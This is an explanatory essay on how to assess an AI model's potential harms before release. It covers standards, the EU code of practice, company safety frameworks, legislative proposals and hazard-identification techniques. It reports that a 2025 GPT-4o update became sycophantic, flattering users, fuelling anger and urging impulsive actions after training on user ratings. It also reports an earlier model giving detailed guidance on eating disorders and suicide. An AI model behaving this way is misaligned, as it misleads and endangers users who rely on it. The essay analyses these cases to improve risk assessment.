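# Assessing what harms a new AI model could cause before deployment: why there is no standard procedure, and how to begin

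## What harm, hazard and risk mean, and what an assessment must establish

Before a company releases a new AI model, or builds a product on one, it can try to work out what harm the release might do. This is a form of risk assessment, which makers of aircraft and medical devices have done for decades. It is harder for general-purpose models because developers release them without a single intended use. The same model may correct a school essay for one person and answer a question about chest pain for another. Developers, regulators and researchers have produced many lists of possible harms and many tests, but they have not agreed on a procedure for judging how seriously to take each possible harm.

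### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can release a model without assessing a concern it already knows about. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the new version because it had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

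OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts, on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the launch process. It launched the update on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite some testers'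 unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The likely cause was in training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial on their own. It came to believe that together these changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

The concern was not new at OpenAI. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly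 flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the A/B test results.

By August 2025 OpenAI had such a measurement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's testing, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main (lower is better). In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. So the missing test was feasible. But a score of this kind measures how sycophantic the answers are, not whether they harm anyone.

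### Harm, hazard and risk

Risk managers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. A *harm* is an adverse outcome for people, organisations or society. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which proposes short standard records of single risks, gives a swimming pool as an example of a hazard. The harm occurs when someone who cannot swim drowns in it. The risk depends on the depth of the water, whether small children live next door, and whether there is a fence, which would lower the risk without changing the hazard.

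If a language model tends to state wrong drug doses with confidence, that tendency is the hazard, and the harm is a patient taking a wrong dose and falling ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people a month ask the model about a dose, 1% of the answers are wrong, and one person in twenty acts on the answer without checking it. Then about five people a month take a wrong dose, and the severity of the harm depends on the drug. A warning that got half of the people who don't check to do so would prevent as many wrong doses as halving the model's error rate, but a test of the model alone would not show that improvement.

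The words are easy to mix up. Derczynski and colleagues at one point call false information a harm, although by their own definitions a false sentence is a hazard until it leaves someone worse off. A hazard can cause harm almost immediately, as a graphic description of violence can hurt someone who merely reads it. Other outputs cause harm only after further events. If a chatbot reveals its confidential instructions, the company that wrote them suffers only when someone recognises them as genuine and uses them.

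Some management standards define "risk" more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower definition from product safety, the probability and severity of harm to people, because they are concerned with protecting life and physical integrity. Under the broader definition, a company can enter a loss of revenue and an injury to a user in the same risk register.

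The same output can carry a high risk in one setting and a low one in another, because risk depends on what people do with the output. Derczynski and colleagues use false claims as their example: the risk may be high when someone asks a model for political information and low when someone uses it for creative writing. If a chatbot tells a voter that polling stations close at six when they close at eight, the voter may miss the chance to vote. The same statement in a novel does no harm, because nobody presents it as true.

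The effect of a safeguard also depends on where it is used. Automatic filters are more likely to wrongly mark African American English as toxic, so a filter that protects readers on one service may wrongly block people who write in that dialect on another.

### Model, product and deployment context

A *model* is the trained system, which takes in text or images and returns an output. People usually use it through a *product*, which adds an interface and often a memory of earlier conversations, content filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator supplies with each conversation). The *deployment context* includes the product, the people who use it, their languages, the tools connected to the model and the safeguards around it.

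OpenAI repaired its April update at two of these levels. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, which is part of the product. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. The prompt change was fast but limited. OpenAI noted in the *GPT-5 System Card* that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than changes in post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how a model responds.

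The company could do both because it owned the model and the product, which often have different owners. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, ran on an OpenAI model through an interface for outside developers. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some of its users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies. OpenAI had not trained the model for therapy. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Replika designed the app, while OpenAI controlled access to the model and the terms of use. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Users also have some control, through their instructions to a chatbot and especially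 through what they do with its answers.

The chain is longer for models that anyone may download. For example, one company releases a model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for some purpose), and a third puts the result into a customer-support app. Derczynski and colleagues concluded that they could not specify who in such a chain should assess the risks. Three years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found no standard way to list who depends on whom or to divide responsibilities.

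Anyone reading a test result needs to know whether it describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on challenging safety prompts for the model without its production safeguards, because the company wanted to check the model's own behaviour. When it tested answers to users under 18, it left the protections for that age group on. Both choices are reasonable, but the under-18 scores describe something closer to a product than to the model alone. OpenAI also warns that it built these tests around difficult cases, so the error rates do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

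### From a harm statement to a structured assessment

A *harm statement* is a claim that a model could cause some harm, without specifying how, to whom or how probably. An example is "A sycophantic chatbot could damage its users' mental health." This may well be true, but it is of very little use to a team deciding whether to launch a model. A *structured assessment* is a procedure for getting from a harm statement to a judgement of the risk, recorded so that another person can check or repeat it. The procedure has to answer at least six questions, which the table applies to the mental health example.

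| Question | What the assessors would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Whether the effect falls on users in general or mainly on a smaller group, such as people prone to delusional thinking |
| In what use? | Whether it arises in long personal conversations, in requests for advice, or in any exchange at all |
| After what events? | For example: a user voices a false belief, the chatbot affirms it for days, nobody else contradicts it, and the user acts on it |
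| How probably? | In what share of users, or of conversations, this happens over a stated period |
| How badly? | Whether it ends in embarrassment, lost money, a stay in hospital or a death |
| Compared with what? | The previous version of the model, a competitor's chatbot, or no chatbot |

Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them were hospitalised and three died. These cases are good evidence of severity, but they don't establish a probability because nobody knows how many others the reporters missed. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, the equivalent of 560,000 people. This is a frequency, but it lacks a comparison.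 Some of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the figure does not distinguish them from people whom the chatbot made worse.

The lack of a comparison also affected the repair. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it had also launched without a sycophancy test. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency. To judge these allegations, a court will need answers to several of the questions in the table.

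Established risk management standards divide the work into roughly five stages, and Ziosi and colleagues follow the same order for AI. In *planning*, the assessors decide which system they are assessing and in what context, what they want to achieve, and how much risk they would accept. In *identification*, they look for hazards, events that could turn a hazard into a harm, the consequences, and existing controls. In *analysis*, they gather evidence, including tests of the model, and estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. In *evaluation*, they compare the estimate with the limits they set during planning and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In *mitigation*, they reduce the risk until it is acceptable, for instance by retraining the model, changing the product or restricting who can use it.

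The word "evaluation" often causes confusion. At an AI company, an "evaluation", or "eval", is usually a test of a model, which in risk management belongs to analysis. OpenAI ran many such tests in April 2025, but its analysis lacked one for a hazard it had already identified. Its planning also lacked a settled rule for what to do when the metrics looked good but the testers felt uneasy. OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

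Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits are each part of an assessment, though people sometimes mistake them for the whole. Red-teamers try to make a system behave harmfully. When they succeed, they prove that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of test items. Developers can use it to compare models on one kind of failure, but they learn little from it about any particular deployment, and it becomes outdated as models and language change. An auditor checks a system or a company's procedures against stated requirements, so an audit can be only as thorough as those requirements.

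## What standards and laws ask for, and why they do not add up to a procedure

An auditor looking for requirements to check an AI company against has many to choose from. International bodies have published standards on risk in general and on AI in particular. The US government has a framework, the EU has a law with a detailed code of practice, and a dozen companies have written their own frameworks. Even with all these documents, there is no standard procedure for assessing what harms a new model could cause.

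Most of these standards and laws follow roughly the same stages, from planning to mitigation, and a team that took them seriously would decide before testing how much risk it was willing to accept. But they leave open the points on which assessors are most likely to differ. Suppose two developers assess how much the same model's sycophancy could harm users' mental health. At one company, five employees meet for an afternoon and record the harm as "unlikely" but "serious". The other company spends two months simulating long conversations and interviewing psychiatrists, and estimates, say, between 10 and 60 extra hospital admissions a year per million users. Both have identified, analysed and evaluated a risk, yet nobody could tell from their results whether they agree. A standard procedure would tell both teams what evidence to collect, how to turn it into an estimate and how to report it.

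### International standards and the NIST framework

Most of the international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often publish jointly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the main American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). All the documents in the table are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

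| Document | What it offers an assessor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | A general process for managing any risk an organisation faces | The methods, and how much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Advice for writers of safety standards: start from intended use and foreseeable misuse, then reduce the risk until it is tolerable | What is tolerable for a particular product |
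| IEC 31010 (2019) | Descriptions of several dozen assessment techniques, with advice on choosing among them | Which of them suit an AI model |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | A version of ISO 31000 for AI | Tests, scales and limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for the way an organisation manages AI, including risk and impact assessments | How to carry out the assessments, and what result is good enough |
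| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing and documenting an AI system's effects on people and society | How to measure the effects and weigh them |
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | Outcomes to aim for under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | Measurements, and how much risk to accept |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, with more than 200 suggested actions | Which actions to take, and when they are enough |

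A company can combine several of these, for example by taking its overall process from ISO 31000, its techniques from IEC 31010 and its focus on injury to people from Guide 51. Some industries also have standards for particular products, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices.

ISO 14971 also leaves manufacturers to set their own limits on acceptable risk, but that matters less for an insulin pump than for a general-purpose language model, because the pump's maker has far more information and guidance. The maker knows what the device is for and who will use it. It can study decades of reports on how earlier pumps failed and follow detailed standards for infusion pumps, and in most countries it must satisfy a regulator before selling the device. These supply much of the detail that ISO 14971 leaves out.

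The AI standards don't yet make up for this. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task such as sorting job applications, and that their drafters did most of the work before general-purpose models became prominent. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in the table that a company can be certified against, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

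ISO/IEC 42005 probably comes closest to what a first-time assessor needs. Someone following it describes the system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the people it could affect, and the benefits and harms to them. This would make a bare harm statement much more specific, but it would not settle whether the two developers in the example should have simulated conversations, or how many.

NIST's framework has a similar limit. Under its "map" function, an organisation records why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. NIST expects others to write profiles for particular sectors, such as finance or health care, where a use is easier to define. NIST's own Generative AI Profile covers a whole technology, so it gives a broad list of actions from which each organisation must choose.

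### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks that are specific to the most powerful capabilities and could significantly affect the whole EU market. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

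Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider must complete the following steps before it places a model on the market:

1. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. It must also include four risks that the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
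2. It writes scenarios in which each of these risks leads to harm.
3. It analyses each risk. This means gathering background information (from incident records or interviews, for instance), testing the model, working out the pathways to harm, and estimating how probable and severe the harm is.
4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has set itself, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment and for safeguards that fail.
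5. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The provider then reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and must keep monitoring the model after release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a comprehensive risk management process. That description is fair, because the code contains every stage of an assessment in a sensible order and signatories may not skip any of them.

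Within each stage, though, the provider has a lot of freedom. It must write "appropriate" scenarios, but it decides their number and level of detail. Its risk modelling methods must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The code doesn't name such a method. A provider may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix of probability and impact, or as a probability distribution. The five employees with their free afternoon would probably fail the state-of-the-art requirement, but the code doesn't specify what they should do instead.

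The code's scope is also narrower than the range of harms a model can cause. Whether it would have covered GPT-4o's sycophancy is debatable. Public mental health is among the examples that providers must draw on when they list risks, and manipulation is one of the four compulsory subjects. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even a fairly weak model can flatter its users. The chapter doesn't apply to a company that merely builds a product on someone else's model, although the model's provider should consider the systems others will put the model into, as far as it can foresee them.

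The experts who chaired the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. The chairs asked the Commission to revise the threshold, to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

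The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. Companies may build many high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, on general-purpose models, but the EU has postponed some of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026).

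### What companies have written for themselves

The code also requires each signatory to write a safety framework, a document that explains how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. Several developers already had one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how officials encouraged companies to publish their policies before an international summit on AI safety that November. After a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

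Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

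| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The median of 16% for "risk identification" combines scores for classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and risk modelling, which means tracing how a risk leads to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Such frameworks are of little use against an unexpected hazard, or a familiar one outside those categories, such as sycophancy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider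 could measure.

The percentages have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and what the companies do may be better or worse. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. Their criteria come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also took part in the scoring study. A company may reasonably doubt that an AI model needs the same paperwork as a nuclear power station. But the complaint about vague wording does not depend on the criteria, because nobody can check later whether a company kept a promise that it "may consider" pausing development.

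This matters more now that legislators have begun to rely on the frameworks. California's law SB-53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish one, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives developers an incentive to promise less, because a framework with fewer commitments is harder to violate.

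### Why developers and regulators have not agreed on a method

Part of the explanation is that safety engineers normally start from a product's intended use, as Guide 51 and the NIST framework do. Once engineers know that a ladder is for one adult standing upright, they can decide which loads to test. But products with many uses can also be assessed. Industrial chemicals have many uses, and EU law requires manufacturers to assess many of the hazardous ones use by use, describing how people come into contact with the substance. A customer whose use the supplier has not covered may have to do the assessment itself.

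Something similar might work for models but would be harder. A solvent is equally flammable whoever buys it, but a model may gain new abilities when a customer connects it to a web browser or finds a better way of prompting it. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for this reason.

Products built on a model usually have narrower uses than the model itself. A pharmacy chain that adds a chatbot to its website can say who will use it, in which languages, and what kinds of questions they will ask. Existing standards are quite helpful for a product like this, because its use can be assessed. But ChatGPT is also a product, and people use it for almost everything its model can do. And the pharmacy's assessment cannot cover someone who wants help with a cyberattack, since that person can go to whichever product has the weakest safeguards.

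Dividing responsibility is also difficult, because the developer knows most about the model while the company that deploys it knows most about the users. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that large developers in the UK have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks or prevent harm. If neither company has to do the whole assessment, each can leave the difficult parts to the other.

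Other industries with long supply chains do have safety rules, though. Regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, and both manufacturers know what they have to prove. So the division of responsibility may explain why companies have not voluntarily adopted a common procedure, but a legislature could assign the duties. The hardest case is a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, because the developer may never learn who is using it or for what.

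An assessor doesn't need a new procedure for every model, although people in the industry often say that models change too fast for standards. An international standard typically takes about three years to write, while OpenAI released and began to withdraw its GPT-4o update within a few days. But ISO 31000 dates from 2018, and no development in AI since then has made it wrong.

It has lasted partly because it contains few details that could become outdated, such as tests or numerical limits. The more exactly a standard describes the work, the sooner it needs revising. To avoid this, the EU code uses "state of the art" where it could have named a method, which makes it less precise but should keep it current for longer. Another solution is to keep the steps fixed and publish the tests separately, in guidance that is easy to update. Ziosi and colleagues mention such guidance from the Frontier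 Model Forum, an industry body, and from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Developers may also have little to gain from a common method. It would let customers and regulators compare their models, and it might delay a launch while a competitor went ahead. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others may follow. Some had also weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification.

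But companies have some reasons to cooperate. According to the Commission, those that follow the code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to ensure that people remain in control of the future. Calling for standards is easy, so a better sign of cooperation would be for competing companies to adopt the same method and publish results that made one of them look bad.

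These explanations imply different remedies. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in AI risk management into those where scientists or engineers have not reached a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all.

Predicting how people will misuse a model whose abilities depend on its tools seems to be a scientific problem that more rules won't solve, because nobody yet knows how to do it well. *Capability thresholds* are levels of model ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Their use looks more like a conflict with established practice, because Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Even the EU code requires providers to define their risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. Standards bodies and developers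 would have to decide whether such a threshold can be used in place of an estimate of harm, and under what conditions.

Poor implementation is easier to recognise. Manufacturers following safety standards have long had to consider foreseeable misuse, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Developers have also been uneven in adopting model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. A regulator could simply require both practices.

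The scores from the study of company frameworks give a rough idea of how much each kind of problem matters. In governance, a company could reach 75% by adopting its peers' best practices, yet the median is 20%. At least one company has already written down each of the practices needed to reach 75%, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the gap. In risk analysis and evaluation, a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would still reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis may still be under development. If they are right, pressure from regulators would improve governance fairly quickly but would do less to improve risk estimates.

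### Whether one procedure would be an improvement

A common procedure would make assessments comparable. OpenAI was able to say that its newer model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o because it had run the same test on both. A hospital choosing between that model and a competitor's would need results from both companies on the same test, or at least on tests that measure the same thing. A common procedure would also save money, especially for small companies that cannot afford to invent a method, and it would let outsiders see if a developer quietly relaxed its limits from one year to the next.

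Many campaigners want governments to set the rules. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits. It argues that companies have broken the public's trust too often to write their own rules. This is a good reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it doesn't show that the government would know what to put in the standard.

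Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Critics of early standardisation worry that a standard written now might fix one side's answer in place. If every developer used the same tests, all of them could miss the same hazard, and developers would have a reason to train their models to pass those tests. Assessors might also treat the work as form-filling, particularly if the regulator checks that a form exists but not whether its contents are true.

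New York City has tried a precise, compulsory procedure on a small scale. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women, any auditor with the same data would calculate a ratio of 0.75 for women.

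The compulsory calculation leaves out age and disability, and the law sets no ratio below which an employer must stop using the tool. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit might have no tool or might have decided that its tool was exempt.

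So the ratio could be calculated, but the public learned little from it about hiring in the city. Standardisation is not necessarily to blame, because the ratio is useful and the law might have achieved more if it had covered every hiring tool and the city had checked which employers used one. Standardising assessments of general-purpose models would be harder, because no single ratio captures most of what could go wrong. A more modest approach would be to standardise the record of an assessment and let the assessor choose the method. The two developers from the start of this section would still produce different estimates, but a reader could see that one had consulted psychiatrists while the other had relied on an afternoon's discussion.

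### Proposals before the UK Parliament and the US Congress

A procedure also needs someone to decide which harms count and how much harm society will accept. In the UK, nobody has done this for the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that the government must ultimately make these decisions, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament.

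This complaint would stand even if tests could predict exactly how many people a chatbot would make ill and how many it would help. Someone would still have to decide whether to allow the launch, and a developer that stands to profit from it is poorly placed to decide for everyone else. The committee notes that the UK has no legislation on the safety of the most advanced models. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. If its assessment differs from a company's, nothing guarantees that anyone will act on the difference.

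The committee thinks the UK may need several approaches at once, including rules for known risks and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. A rule for a known risk can specify a test, whereas a general duty would leave the method to the developer. The duty would cover harms nobody had thought to list, but a court or regulator might judge only afterwards whether the developer had done enough. The developer therefore could not be sure in advance that its assessment was adequate.

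Members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who would do the testing and whether there would be a binding standard.

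| Bill | Who would check models | Rules for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licensing system: each advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

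The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three, and the only one with a sponsor from each party. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If Congress passed it, the regulator would have to decide much of what existing standards leave open, including what a developer must show about a model before releasing it. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

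External checks may begin sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unless Congress acts unusually fast, those auditors will start work before it has decided what to check the models against.

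## Finding the harms that a particular model could cause

Auditors who have not been told what to check must first list the harms that the particular model or product could cause.

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the previous section wants such a list for its chatbot, which answers customers' questions about medicines. An assessor would describe the chatbot, list everyone it could affect, including people who never use it, and ask what could go wrong for each of them. A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child and get the adult dose. A pharmacist might spend the morning correcting the chatbot's mistakes. The assessor would then compare these ideas with published lists of harms and records of past failures, and enter every plausible harm in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues add that the register should record the assumptions and methods behind the list, which would let a later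 reader see what the assessor had not examined.

The list will still be incomplete, partly because people find new uses for a product. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the example of software built to judge the tone of product reviews, which other people later used to predict suicidal intent. They also cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described decades ago: a new technology is easy to change, but its effects on society are hard to foresee, and by the time they are obvious, changing it has become expensive.

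Other gaps are avoidable. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work, and Boyarskaya and colleagues read these discussions in 35 papers. Some researchers treated harm as harm to a company, or as something that happens only in wars and mass disasters. Others assumed that only users have bad intentions, or that theoretical work has no effects to discuss. An assessor who made any of these mistakes would leave whole groups of people off the list. The 35 papers were the ones already online, so they don't show how common the mistakes are.

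### Published lists of harms

Assessors can use a harm taxonomy, a list of harms grouped by kind, to check for harms they have overlooked. One of the first for language models, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), has six groups: discrimination and hate speech; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from how people interact with chatbots, such as trusting one too much because it seems human; and environmental and economic harms.

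Renee Shelby and colleagues (2023) covered algorithms in general. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, summarise the five types of harm in that taxonomy:

- *Allocative* harms: people lose access to jobs, housing, health care or money.
- *Quality-of-service* harms: a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- *Interpersonal* harms: people lose privacy, control over their lives or well-being.
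- *Representational* harms: a system stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group.
- *Social system* harms: effects on society as a whole, such as deeper inequality or environmental damage.

The pharmacy's assessor might have thought mainly about wrong doses until the second type led them to ask, for example, whether the chatbot understands Polish as well as English.

There are now dozens of such lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that collects risks from them, held over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025) and 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by 30 March 2026 (Slattery, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). Its compilers classify each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They also sort the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.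 The domains range from discrimination to failures of the AI system itself.

Nobody will work through 1,725 entries for a pharmacy chatbot, and an assessor could consider all 24 subdomains and still not think of the parent and the paracetamol. Ziosi and colleagues repeat Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett's warning that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking. The repository's growth is also hard to interpret, since a new framework may describe an old risk in new words.

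Boyarskaya and colleagues suggest that a general checklist may narrow the range of harms people imagine, because it ignores differences between technologies and between the people they affect. If so, assessors should write down their own ideas before consulting a taxonomy of harms.

### Safety engineering techniques, tried on a chatbot

Engineers have long used structured techniques to find out what could go wrong in a chemical plant or an aircraft. Each technique would prompt the pharmacy's assessors to ask different questions about the same chatbot.

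In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a design to find possible deviations from what the designers intended. For the dose in a chatbot's answer, "more" means a dose that is too high, and "no" means an answer without a dose, which leaves the customer to guess. The pharmacy intends its chatbot to repeat the dose on the leaflet, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no intended answer to most questions people will ask.

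The *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT) is a guided form of brainstorming. A facilitator offers prompts such as "timing" or "amount", and the team turns them into questions, such as "What if a customer asks about an overdose at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is on duty?" or "What if someone keeps rephrasing a question until the chatbot gives the answer they want?" SWIFT doesn't require a precise design, so it suits a general-purpose model better than HAZOP does. Its drawbacks are that there is always another question to ask, and that the team's choice of questions depends on its members' experience.

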